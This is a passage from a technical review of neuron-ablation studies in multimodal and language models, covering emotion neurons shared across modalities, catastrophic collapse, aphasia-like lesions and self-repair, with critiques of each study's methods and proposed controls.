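Each description contained the name of its label, so the rule might have picked neurons for the word "angry" instead of the emotion. Lin and colleagues rewrote the emotion sentences with synonyms such as "furious" and "joyful" and selected neurons again in Qwen2.5-Omni. The new sets overlapped with the old ones by 0.52 to 0.53 on average, and removing them did nearly as much harm (11.2% compared with 13.0% at $k$ = 2,000). So the neurons are not tied to one word, at least for this task and model. They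 might still represent the meaning of a group of words, but we would expect that of a hub for emotion too.

A more serious concern is that the ablations covered the question as well as the audio, and the options in an emotion question are themselves emotion words. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, 2026) supports this concern. Chen and colleagues ran five models with silence in place of the recording, then copied in activations from a run with the real clip, one text position at a time. The last token had the largest effect on the answer, but for some attributes the option words also had an effect in the middle layers. They interpret this effect as a sign that reading an option leads the model to look up the matching audio at that point.

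Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the emotion test in Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the neurons only at the audio tokens. The loss on the emotion task now began at 12,804 neurons instead of 1,618, and the loss on the comparison tasks at 189,409 instead of 71,812. The loss was still selective, so the neurons do matter while the model processes the sound. But producing it took about eight times as many neurons, which suggests that much of the original loss arose at the question or the answer.

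They also compared the shared neurons with an equal number of the neurons most distinctive for audio, whether or not those responded to text. Removing either set did about the same damage. The median shared neuron was 1.5 to 5 times further down the audio ranking than the median neuron in the audio set, so removing the shared neurons did more harm than their audio ranks would suggest. Excluding the neurons that were in both sets would make this comparison sharper. Between 37% and 74% of the shared neurons ranked below every neuron in the audio set, so most of the rest were probably in both.

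Unreadable answers can't explain the losses. At the onsets, the three models gave none after the ablation, except on Audio Flamingo 3's gender task, where 2% of responses were unreadable.

Another possible explanation for the result is that zeroing these neurons disturbs the residual stream more than zeroing random neurons does, because the rule tends to select neurons with large activations. The audio-only set is a better control for this than random neurons, since it came from the same kind of ranking. Mean ablation would test this explanation more directly.

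### Why DeSTA2.5-Audio differs

In DeSTA2.5-Audio, steering worked for few labels, and removing the shared neurons for animals or language hurt the other tasks as early as the targeted one. For language, the transcripts are a likely reason. Every clip in that task gets a transcript in the language spoken, so the model can read the answer without using the audio. Lin and colleagues could identify the right language from the script or from common words in 83% of the transcripts, which they regard as a lower bound.

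The transcript can't explain the result for animals, because the speech detector rejected 94% of those clips and only about 1% of the transcripts named the right animal. The overlap was 0.094 for matching labels and 0.075 for mismatched ones, the smallest ratio in the study, so the rule may have found few neurons specific to particular animals. DeSTA2.5-Audio's frozen decoder could also explain the result, since Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 both adjusted theirs to audio. But its decoder is also a different language model, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations. A frozen decoder doesn't prevent selective effects in general, because the gender task in this model had the earliest onset of all, at 317 neurons.

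Chen and colleagues found another difference using the same four attributes. They copied the activations at all text positions, one layer at a time. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovery of the right answer increased gradually with the depth of the copied layer and levelled off after layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, earlier relatives of Qwen2.5-Omni, there was almost no recovery until the final third of the layers. Information about the sound seems to reach the text positions over more layers in DeSTA2.5-Audio. It might therefore be spread over more neurons, each less distinctive, but neither study tested this.

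### The missing test on text

All four tasks in Lin and colleagues' study require the model to recognise something in a recording, so their ablations show only that recognition from sound depends on the shared neurons. The comparison tasks also use recordings, so a selective loss can't come from general damage to audio processing.

Testing recognition from text would take a third set of questions without any audio. A short passage could describe someone who finds that a friend has lied to her and throws his letters into the fire, followed by the question of how she feels and the same lettered options. The passage should avoid emotion words, so that the model can't answer by matching a word to an option. The neurons should come from the existing selection, which used other sentences, and the researchers should remove them at the passage alone, at the question alone and at both. The same must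 be done with recordings. Three explanations of the present results then make different predictions:

| What the shared neurons do | Removed at the recording | Removed at the passage | Removed at the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent emotion for both modalities | Recognition from sound falls | Recognition from text falls | Either may fall |
| Respond to text but serve only sound | Recognition from sound falls | No change | Recognition from sound may fall |
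| Help to read the options | No change | No change | Both fall |

The audio-position check already counts against the last row as a full explanation. It can't distinguish between the first two.

Such a test needs its own comparison tasks in text, such as identifying an animal from a description of its habits. It also needs two reference sets of neurons, those most distinctive for text and those most distinctive for audio. Because the decoder may recognise anger in a passage by a wider margin than in a voice, the researchers should report the logit difference for both modalities.

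### Emotion neurons in speech and faces

Zhao and several co-authors have come closer to such a test, though with faces instead of text. They began with speech. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) recorded how often each neuron had a positive activation for each emotion. They assigned each neuron to the emotion for which it was active most often, and scored it by the difference between that frequency and the next highest. Removing the top 0.5% of neurons for an emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by 12 to 15 percentage points in three models, while accuracy on the other emotions rose slightly. When they chose neurons only by how often they were active, removing them lowered accuracy either slightly or by an equally large amount for all emotions. In Audio Flamingo 3, accuracy fell by 35 points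 on both the target emotion and the others.

In a later study, *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) selected one set of neurons using voices and another using photographs of faces, then removed each set during the other task. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the matching emotion.

| Model | Faces, neurons from faces | Faces, neurons from voices | Voices, neurons from voices | Voices, neurons from faces |
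|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | −25.8 | −18.1 | −14.9 | −8.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −10.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −10.4 | −7.2 | −11.7 | −7.3 |

Ablating neurons chosen from one modality had between half and four-fifths as much effect in the other. Ablating random sets of neurons changed accuracy by about one point at most, and the average change on the other emotions was similar. The effect across modalities is stronger evidence for shared neurons than overlap between lists, because the researchers chose the neurons without using the modality in which they measured the drop in accuracy. The results for MiniCPM-o-4.5 should count for less, since it recognised only 27% of the emotions in voices before any ablation, compared with 20% for guessing.

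These figures don't show whether removing the neurons for anger makes the model worse at recognizing anger or only less likely to answer "angry". The second effect alone could lower accuracy on angry faces and raise it a little on other faces, which is consistent with the slight gains on other emotions. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the neurons for all labels together. Reporting how often the model wrongly answers "angry" before and after the ablation would help to distinguish the two explanations.

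Neurons chosen from different recordings can also differ widely within one modality. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) selected emotion neurons separately from speech in eight languages and found that the Jaccard overlap between the sets was mostly below 0.10. Each language came from a single collection of recordings, so speakers and recording conditions may explain part of the difference. They used larger sets than Lin and colleagues and a different selection rule, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but an overlap of 0.1 or 0.2 between audio and text doesn't look low next to the overlap between languages.

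How much two modalities share also depends on the model. In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) selected neurons that distinguish the input language, once from speech and once from text. In Qwen2-Audio, 45% to 47% of them were in both selections. In SeamlessM4T, a translation model with separate encoders for speech and text, 5% to 7% were, fewer than the 14% to 15% for random neurons. *Who Wins the Conflict?*, however, found an overlap of only about 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio between the components that mattered for speech and those that mattered for text, measured at the positions of the recording or text itself. In another model, Ultravox, the overlap was over 0.40. That study looked at what a speaker said instead of which language they used, and it selected components by their estimated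 effect on the answer.

Nakai and colleagues also took neurons they had linked to the output language during speech recognition and set them to values typical of another language while SeamlessM4T repeated written sentences. Some of the output switched language, and the effect was about a third to a half as strong as in speech recognition. This is evidence that speech and text share some control over the language a model writes in, but the experiment tested how the model produces an answer. None of these studies removed neurons chosen using sound and then measured what a model could still recognise in text.

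## When removal damages every ability

A component that the whole network needs is easy to mistake for a hub, because removing either one lowers recognition from every modality. Removing a random set of the same size as a control doesn't separate the two, because that usually does little harm. They can be told apart only by the model's performance on the comparison tasks, or by its answers if these are no longer readable.

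### Collapse from a handful of neurons

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for small sets of neurons whose removal stops a vision-language model from working completely. They studied LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with about seven billion parameters. They ranked LLaVA's neurons by the size of their activations, and InstructBLIP's by both activation size and the gradient of the loss. They then removed neurons from the top of the ranking while the model described photographs of ten kinds of object.

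They measured the damage with perplexity and the CLIP score. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about each token, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens. The CLIP score measures how well a description fits its photograph, and they treated scores below 22 as no better than chance. They counted a model as collapsed if one more step of removal raised its perplexity at least tenfold and its CLIP score was 22 or lower.

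In LLaVA, removing five feed-forward neurons was enough to make the model collapse for all ten kinds of object. For photographs of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to 8,820. The same five neurons were involved each time, three near the start of the language model and two near its end. The collapsed model produced empty answers or repeated strings of characters, even when the prompt contained no image. Removing five random neurons had a negligible effect, so the usual comparison with a random set would not have shown that these neurons support general abilities rather than a particular concept.

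The four neurons that the paper highlights are four of the 4,096 coordinates of a feed-forward block's output. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Yu and others (2024), which found single weights in language models, known as super weights, with a similarly drastic effect.

InstructBLIP collapsed only after losing between 1,200 and 10,600 feed-forward neurons, depending on the object. The paper describes 1,200 neurons as less than a millionth of the model's parameters, but this compares neurons with weights, and each neuron has thousands of weights. Those 1,200 neurons are about 0.3% of the roughly 352,000 feed-forward neurons in the language model. When Lin and colleagues removed the same share of Qwen2.5-Omni's neurons, its accuracy on emotion began to decline, but its other abilities remained largely intact. The share of neurons removed is therefore a poor predictor of whether the loss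 will be selective.

Partial removal can also make general damage look selective. InstructBLIP's threshold was 1,200 neurons for photographs of cars and 10,600 for photographs of trains. Someone who removed 2,000 neurons and tested only cars and trains would probably have concluded that the neurons were specific to cars. In LLaVA, removing the first four neurons lowered the CLIP score for cars from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed stable, which could look like a loss of vision alone. The models' outputs already contained meaningless fragments at this stage. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models still understood most of their input, but stable perplexity is weak evidence for that.

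Damage to the vision components instead made the descriptions stop fitting the photographs, while perplexity rose no more than about fivefold. In LLaVA, this required removing 17% to 30% of the neurons in the image encoder, or 61% to 97% of those in the adapter. Lu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the main weak point of vision-language models. This is less clear for InstructBLIP, where removing 30 to 150 of the adapter's 9,216 neurons was enough to make the descriptions stop fitting the photographs. These neurons seem to be involved in processing images in general, which text-only comparison tasks would not reveal.

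### How a neuron can matter without carrying a concept

Lu and colleagues suggest that removing the critical neurons disrupts the rank of the matrix that returns the feed-forward block's results to the residual stream. They did not test this explanation, which fits poorly with their own controls. Zeroing four outputs lowers the rank by at most four. Zeroing four random outputs should lower it by about as much, yet the random removals did almost no harm.

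A more likely explanation is the size of the activations. The ranking for LLaVA favoured the largest ones, and these may produce the few very large values, present for almost every input, that also distort cosine similarity. Models of this type also normalise the residual stream before each attention step and each feed-forward block, dividing it by its root mean square. Without the learned scaling factors, the operation is

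$$\mathrm{norm}(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

Suppose that $d$ is 4,096, one dimension has the value 1,000, and every other dimension is 1 or −1. The root mean square is about 15.7, so normalisation shrinks each small value to about 0.064. If ablating one neuron removes the large value, the root mean square falls to 1, and the small values reach the next layer 15.7 times as large as they were during training. Later layers then receive abnormal values for any input, even if the large value was identical for a dog, a kettle and an equation and so carried no information about any of them.

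Another possibility, based on the positions of LLaVA's critical neurons, is that the early ones write a large value that the late ones cancel before the model produces its answer. This is speculative, but if the cancellation failed, normalisation would shrink everything else in the final vector. In the example above, a logit difference of 6 would fall to about 0.4, making the choice of the next token close to random.

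Mean ablation, with a separate average for each position, would help test whether size is what matters, because it would leave a large but nearly constant activation in place. If the model still collapses, variation in the activation probably matters too.

### Neurons shared for inference

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, compared the neurons that language models and vision-language models use for multi-step problems. They counted any row or column of an attention or feed-forward matrix as a neuron. They selected a neuron if removing it changed its layer's output by more than a threshold for every problem in a set. The language models received written maths problems and the vision-language models received geometry problems with diagrams, each followed by the model's own solution.

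Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B shared 4,703 selected neurons, 74.5% of all those selected in either model. Both models build on Qwen2.5, so they may have inherited many of these neurons from it. Cui and colleagues also suggest that some inference neurons are universal, citing a 48.0% overlap between two models they describe as having different language backbones, but elsewhere they list both as built on Llama 3. Matching neurons by their position in a layer would mean little between unrelated networks, because that position is largely arbitrary.

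Cui and colleagues tested whether the shared neurons matter by removing them from three vision-language models. For comparison, they removed an equal number of random neurons from the same layers and matrices. The table shows some of the scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Test | Intact | Without the shared neurons | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, step-by-step (visual maths) | 48.8 | 0.0 | 36.4 |
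| ScienceQA (science questions) | 54.5 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| POPE (yes-or-no questions about photographs) | 86.2 | 0.0 | 75.9 |
| MME (perception and cognition) | 1681 | 0 | 1510 |

All three models scored zero on all eight measures, and Cui and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons are "both necessary and specific" to inference. The results contradict the claim of specificity, because the models also scored zero on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a photograph and hardly requires multi-step inference.

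The zeros also suggest that the models had stopped giving usable answers. ScienceQA is multiple-choice, so a model that had lost all knowledge of science but could still choose an option would score well above zero. The same should be true of a model guessing yes or no on POPE. Intern2.5-VL-4B had already scored 0.000 on the hardest test, MMMU-Pro, before the ablation, so its zero there isn't a loss.

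The selection rule makes general damage likely. It selects neurons that matter for every maths problem, but it doesn't exclude those that matter just as much for describing a beach or copying a sentence. Most of the shared neurons belong to the key matrices, which help determine which positions attention heads take information from. Removing thousands of these neurons could disrupt attention on any task.

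Cui and colleagues also amplified individual neurons and recorded which tokens the models then produced most often. Using GPT-4o to classify the tokens, they linked 96.3% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to mathematics. But according to their formula, they counted these tokens while the model was solving the same problems they had used to select the neurons. A model solving maths problems will produce numbers and operators whichever neuron is amplified, so the 96.3% needs to be compared with the figure for randomly chosen neurons. Some of the paper's examples look more like general-purpose neurons, such as one linked to common function words and another to punctuation.

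### What "necessary and specific" requires

These results do support the claim that the shared neurons are necessary for inference, since the models can't do inference, or anything else, without them. Showing that the neurons are specific to inference would require an ablation that disables inference but leaves other abilities intact. Removing the neurons in steps might have revealed a smaller ablation with this effect, but Cui and colleagues removed the whole set at once.

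Selecting the neurons differently would also help. Researchers could apply the same threshold to prompts that need no inference, such as naming the colour of a car, and discard every neuron that passes on both kinds of prompt. If removing the remaining neurons impaired multi-step problems but not colour naming, that would be evidence of specificity. The simple prompts should match the difficult ones in length and answer format, because otherwise the remaining neurons may only help produce long answers.

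One result from Cui and colleagues fits their interpretation better. They used the weights of a maths-trained language model to adjust only the shared neurons of a vision-language model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the step-by-step score on MathVista rose from 48.8 to 53.3, while POPE barely changed (86.2 before, 86.5 after). Changing these neurons can therefore improve mathematics without harming perception. However, the new weights came from a model trained for mathematics, so similar changes to other neurons might have worked as well. The right comparison would be to adjust an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same way.

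### Imitating aphasia by search

Aphasia is an impairment of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke. Earlier researchers modeled it in small networks built for the purpose, and several groups have since tried to reproduce it in large language models. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts. They replaced the weights of selected experts with random values. They report that damaging experts important for grammar caused deficits resembling Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and that damaging experts important for meaning caused deficits resembling Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense.

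The important experts were found by damaging one at a time and measuring the harm on a test of grammar and a test of meaning. This procedure can also pick out general-purpose experts, since an expert that every sentence needs would rank highly on both tests. Ranking experts by the difference in harm between the two tests would be a better way to find specialised ones.

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried to reproduce individual patients' naming patterns. Each of the 278 patients had named 175 pictures, and the researchers sorted every response into one of seven categories. These include correct answers, semantic errors ("moth" for "butterfly"), formal errors (similar-sounding words with unrelated meanings, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly"), invented words and no response.

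They then damaged one layer at a time in the language model of LLaVA 1.6, leaving the image encoder intact. For a random share of the layer's units, they replaced each weight $w$ with

$$w(1 + \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

The experiment covered 40 layers, ten shares of units from 10% to 100%, and ten noise levels from $\sigma = 1.1$ to $2.0$, which gives 4,000 settings. It ran each setting with 50 random seeds, for 200,000 runs in all. The damage is severe even at the lowest noise level, where about 18% of the affected weights change sign. At the highest level, about 31% do.

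For 79.5% of the patients, at least one run matched the patient in all seven categories. This sounds like a strict test, but the search had a great many chances to succeed. If only one run in 1,000 matched a patient by luck, a search through 4,000 independent runs would still find a match with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{4000} \approx 98\%.$$

The actual runs aren't independent, because similar settings produce similar errors, but there were 50 times as many of them. When Yang and colleagues kept each patient's best setting but took the median over the 50 seeds instead of choosing the best seed, the share matched in all seven categories fell to 37.4%.

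The matching was also lenient, since the tolerance was twice the standard deviation between repeated tests of the same person. For invented words this came to about 23 responses. The average patient produced 14, so a damaged model that produced none would still match the average patient in that category. Mild cases are even easier to match. A patient who names 170 pictures correctly has only five errors to divide among six categories, and almost any mild damage to the model will come close to that pattern.

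Yang and colleagues compared their results with two random baselines. Five settings drawn at random from the model's own runs included a match in at least six categories for 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for five synthetic error profiles. They attribute the difference to the way the model's errors occur together. But the synthetic profiles lack the correlations between categories according to the main text and preserve them according to the supplement, so it is unclear what the difference shows. Neither baseline repeated the full search, so they cannot be used to estimate how many patients the search would have matched by chance.

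Even a match that wasn't due to chance would not locate the damaged function. For each of six example patients, Yang and colleagues compared the setting with the best single run to the setting with the best median. One patient's profile matched damage to 30% of the units in layer 34 and milder damage to 10% of the units in layer 10. For all six patients, both settings matched at least six categories but involved different layers, so the matches give no reason to attribute a patient's errors to one layer rather than the other.

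The choice of units within a layer didn't matter much either. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment by damaging "language units", the units that had responded most distinctively while the model named pictures. Damaging these units matched 58.3% of patients in at least six categories, compared with 59.4% for the default. Their supplement describes the default both as damage to all units and as damage to random sets of equal size, but the main protocol used random sets. When the share of units damaged is 100%, both conditions damage the same units, which would hide part of any difference. Still, this result doesn't support the idea that the language units have a special role in naming.

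The model's failures to match patients may be more informative than its matches. Formal errors, which are real words that sound like the target, made up about 38% of responses in patients who made mostly that kind of error, but at most about 8% in the model, even at its most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model's vocabulary isn't organised by sound, so damage produces invented words instead. They also state that similar outputs don't imply similar mechanisms, and that the settings describe a patient's pattern of errors, not the site of the injury.

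### Symptom profiles with severity held constant

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) first chose which components to damage, then recorded the resulting symptoms in five text-only models of about one billion parameters. Each lesion set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. A separate language model then checked the damaged model's answers for 21 symptoms. They compared attention and feed-forward lesions only within the same model, layer and severity.

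The two types of lesion caused at least one symptom in similar shares of answers, 59.4% for feed-forward lesions and 56.8% for attention lesions. But feed-forward lesions led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and answers that drifted off topic, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. This difference in symptoms remained when Roll and colleagues matched the lesions for total symptoms or for answer length, so greater damage from one type can't easily explain it.

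This is better evidence of different functions than a match found by search, because the experimenters didn't choose the lesions to fit the result. But the difference was small. The distance between the two profiles across all symptoms was 3.73 percentage points, or less than one point per symptom if they all contributed equally. It rose to 8.05 points when the lesions removed the whole matrix. The result also concerns two broad types of machinery and doesn't locate any particular concept within them.

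Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 samples of speech from people with and without aphasia, and found that the models' errors were quite different. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' answers and 10.9% of the human samples, while difficulty finding words appeared in 0.3% of the models' answers and 22.2% of the human samples. Part of the repetition comes from always choosing the most probable next token. The effects of some lesions did resemble one type of aphasia more than another, as Wang, Sun and colleagues had reported, but the resemblance was slight compared with these differences.

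Larger models were harder to damage. At seven billion parameters, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms from lesions confined to one layer, and the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions reappeared only when they damaged several layers at once. Yet Lu and colleagues disabled a model of about that size by removing five neurons, so the size of a lesion alone does not determine how much harm it does.

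## When other components compensate for the removal

Ablation can also lead to the opposite error: an experimenter may conclude that a component is unimportant because removing it hardly changes recognition, even though the network relies on it. This can happen through self-repair, in which later components change their outputs after the removal and make up for part of the loss. Unlike relearning, self-repair needs no retraining.

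A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit difference when everything else keeps its original value. Ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in the logit difference when an experimenter removes the component and lets the rest of the network respond. In the invented example below, an experimenter removes one attention head while a network identifies a photograph of a dog. Each of the first four rows gives a direct contribution to the logit difference between "dog" and "cat".

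| | Intact | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| The removed head | 3.0 | 0 |
| Later heads that can write "dog" | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Later heads that write against "dog" | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Sum | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Change from the final normalisation | 0 | +0.3 |
| Measured logit difference | 6.0 | 5.0 |

If nothing else changed, the logit difference would fall by 3.0, from 6.0 to 3.0. But some later heads write more in favour of "dog" and others write less against it, which brings the difference up to 4.7. The residual stream is also slightly smaller without the head, so the final normalisation divides it by a smaller number, which raises the difference to 5.0. The measured loss is therefore 1.0, so these changes offset 2.0 of the 3.0, or 67%.

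### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small performs the IOI task. They had found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now writing the name. They listed the eight with the largest direct effects after the removal and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, only four of the eight had closely resembled the name movers, and two had copied the wrong name.

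They suspected that the cause was dropout, which favors networks with backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. This shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. They removed one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later components made up for about 70% of the loss.

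Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. On average, the rest of the model restored part of the direct effect of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't estimate the repair once and correct all later measurements by the same percentage.

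### Where the repair comes from

Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation alone can produce some of the repair. If $S$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream before the ablation, $S'$ the number afterwards, $L$ the original logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect, and if no other component responds, then

$$\Delta L = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) L + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

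When $S'$ is smaller than $S$, the first term is positive for a positive logit and offsets part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they consider the figure only a rough guide. How often $S'$ is smaller also depends on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one head's direct effect was largest, $S'$ was smaller than $S$ on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

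Another source of compensation is erasure, in which a later component normally cancels part of what an earlier one writes. Removing the earlier component leaves less to cancel. McGrath and colleagues observed this in late feed-forward blocks, and Rushing and Nanda later traced much of it to small numbers of neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to repairing one head often made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect, even though its layer has 11,008 neurons. In a smaller model, the neurons responsible differed between prompts, so it is hard to make a fixed list of them.

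Whether an ablation understates a head's normal role depends on which kind of repair occurs. In the invented example, if the heads that write against "dog" respond to the removed head, they cancelled 0.5 of its contribution in the intact network. The direct effect of 3.0 therefore overstates its net contribution, which was 2.5. The extra 1.2 from the other heads makes the ablation understate the removed head's role, because the intact network got that support from the removed head.

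Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposing influence that was present all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they set them to a range of values. They write $\lambda = 1$ for the original activation, $\lambda = -1$ for the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and $\lambda = 0$ for the midpoint. Between $-1$ and $1$, the contribution of a later component $r$ was approximately

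$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, the slope was negative, so the component contributed more to the right verdict as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two others fairly well. This suggests that the components respond in proportion to the lost signal, rather than switching on only when it disappears.

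But a component with a negative slope doesn't necessarily work against the right answer in the intact network. If $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, it contributes 0 when $\lambda = 1$ and 1 when $\lambda = 0$, as a dormant backup would. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task and chose components whose outputs resembled words for truth or falsity, so the share with negative slopes may differ for other tasks and components. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked, but their main intervention swaps in an activation from another input, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as a deletion does.

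Their scale also shows how much the replacement value can matter. If $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ the activation on the matching input minus the original activation, replacing the activation with $v$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The neuron in the earlier comparison of replacement values had an activation of 5.2 with a dog and 4.8 without one. Replacing the 5.2 with the average of 5.0 gives $\lambda = 0$, but replacing it with zero gives $\lambda = -25$. Later components may respond differently to such an extreme value, so we may not be able to reliably predict the repair after mean ablation from the repair after zero ablation.

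In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found cancellation in intact networks. In five of the seven families of language models they studied, the contributions of adjacent layers to the residual stream tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. At that cosine, if two contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Removing a layer should therefore also remove some of the correction that normally follows it. This can't explain the backup name movers, though, since GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern.

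### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured each source of repair separately. Their accounting is the same as in the table above:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

The measured loss is $H = D - R - B - N$, where $D$ is the direct contribution removed, $R$ is the gain from heads that write less against the answer, $B$ is the net change in all other components, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. In the invented example, $H = 3.0 - 0.5 - 1.2 - 0.3 = 1.0$. Removing ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL led to a repair of 0.97, of which $B$ accounted for 0.51 and $R$ for 0.32.

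They then compared six Pythia models, which are trained on the same data in the same order. Removing the same direct contribution took different numbers of heads in different models, so they compared the models at $D = 0.5$. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, repaired 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, repaired about 0.12.

One reason is that the larger model has less suppression for a removal to reduce. Two heads that suppress the predicted name lowered the logit difference by about 25% in the smallest model and 5% in the largest. Backup heads still helped in the largest model. When Gupta and colleagues removed a direct contribution of 0.85, the logit difference fell by 0.58 if the backups could respond and by 0.88 if they were held at their original outputs. Yet the net change in the remaining heads' direct contributions was only 0.07, possibly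 because some individual changes cancelled out.

These results show that researchers shouldn't assume a small model's repair rate applies to a large one. They come from a single task with templated prompts, so they don't show that large models generally repair less.

### Components that are used but not necessary

Redundancy can protect an answer even if no component changes its output. Suppose that two heads each add 3.0 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and nothing else contributes. Removing either head leaves a difference of 3.0, so the answer is still right. Removing both leaves 0, so the network no longer favors the right answer. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss the effect of removing one head, which lowers the logit difference by 3.0.

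Wang and colleagues describe a case that is harder to detect. Two identical circuits run in parallel, and the network gives the right answer if either of them does. Removing one circuit changes neither the accuracy nor the output, although both were active. They therefore require a proposed circuit $C$ to behave like the full network $M$ even after researchers remove the same components $K$ from both. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the quantity

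$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

should be small for every choice of $K$ within the circuit. Their own circuit for IOI, which includes the backup heads, failed this test. A search for the worst $K$ found a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full network's logit difference.

A component is necessary if the network fails without it, and used if its output influences the answer in the intact network. The name movers are used but hardly necessary. A completely dormant backup is neither until the components it can replace are removed. An ablation with almost no effect is evidence that the component isn't necessary under those conditions, but it doesn't show that the component is unused.

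The distinction matters for any input that a network can recognise in several ways. Suppose someone says "I'm furious" in an angry voice, and an audio-language model receives both the acoustics and a transcript, as DeSTA2.5-Audio does. The table gives invented logit differences between "angry" and "happy".

| Removed | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | |
| Components for the acoustic route | 5.5 | 0.5 |
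| Components for the transcript route | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | −1.0 | 7.0 |

Ablating the acoustic components alone would suggest that the model makes little use of tone of voice. The joint ablation shows that either route can largely replace the other, but not how much the model normally uses each, since one might be a dormant backup. A recording of neutral words, such as "the table is by the window", spoken in the same angry voice removes the evidence of anger from the transcript without changing the network. If ablating the acoustic components now causes a large drop in performance, the model can recognise anger from the voice, an ability the first ablation did not reveal.

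Unequal repair can also make a hub look specialized. Suppose a component contributes 3.0 to recognition from each of images, sound and text, and backups restore 2.0 for text only. Ablating the component will then reduce recognition by 3.0 for images and sound but by 1.0 for text, so it will seem to serve mainly images and sound. None of these studies of self-repair used images or sound, so it is unknown how often this happens.

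### Remedies and their costs

Of the remedies, measuring direct effects takes the least computation. One forward pass and the output vectors for the possible answers are enough to calculate the direct effect of every component, and later components cannot respond. The method is useful for heads that write the answer but nearly useless for a hub earlier in the network because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, only components at the position where the answer appears can have a direct effect. A neuron at the image tokens can influence the answer only through later attention heads, so its direct effect is zero even if all recognition from photographs depends on it.

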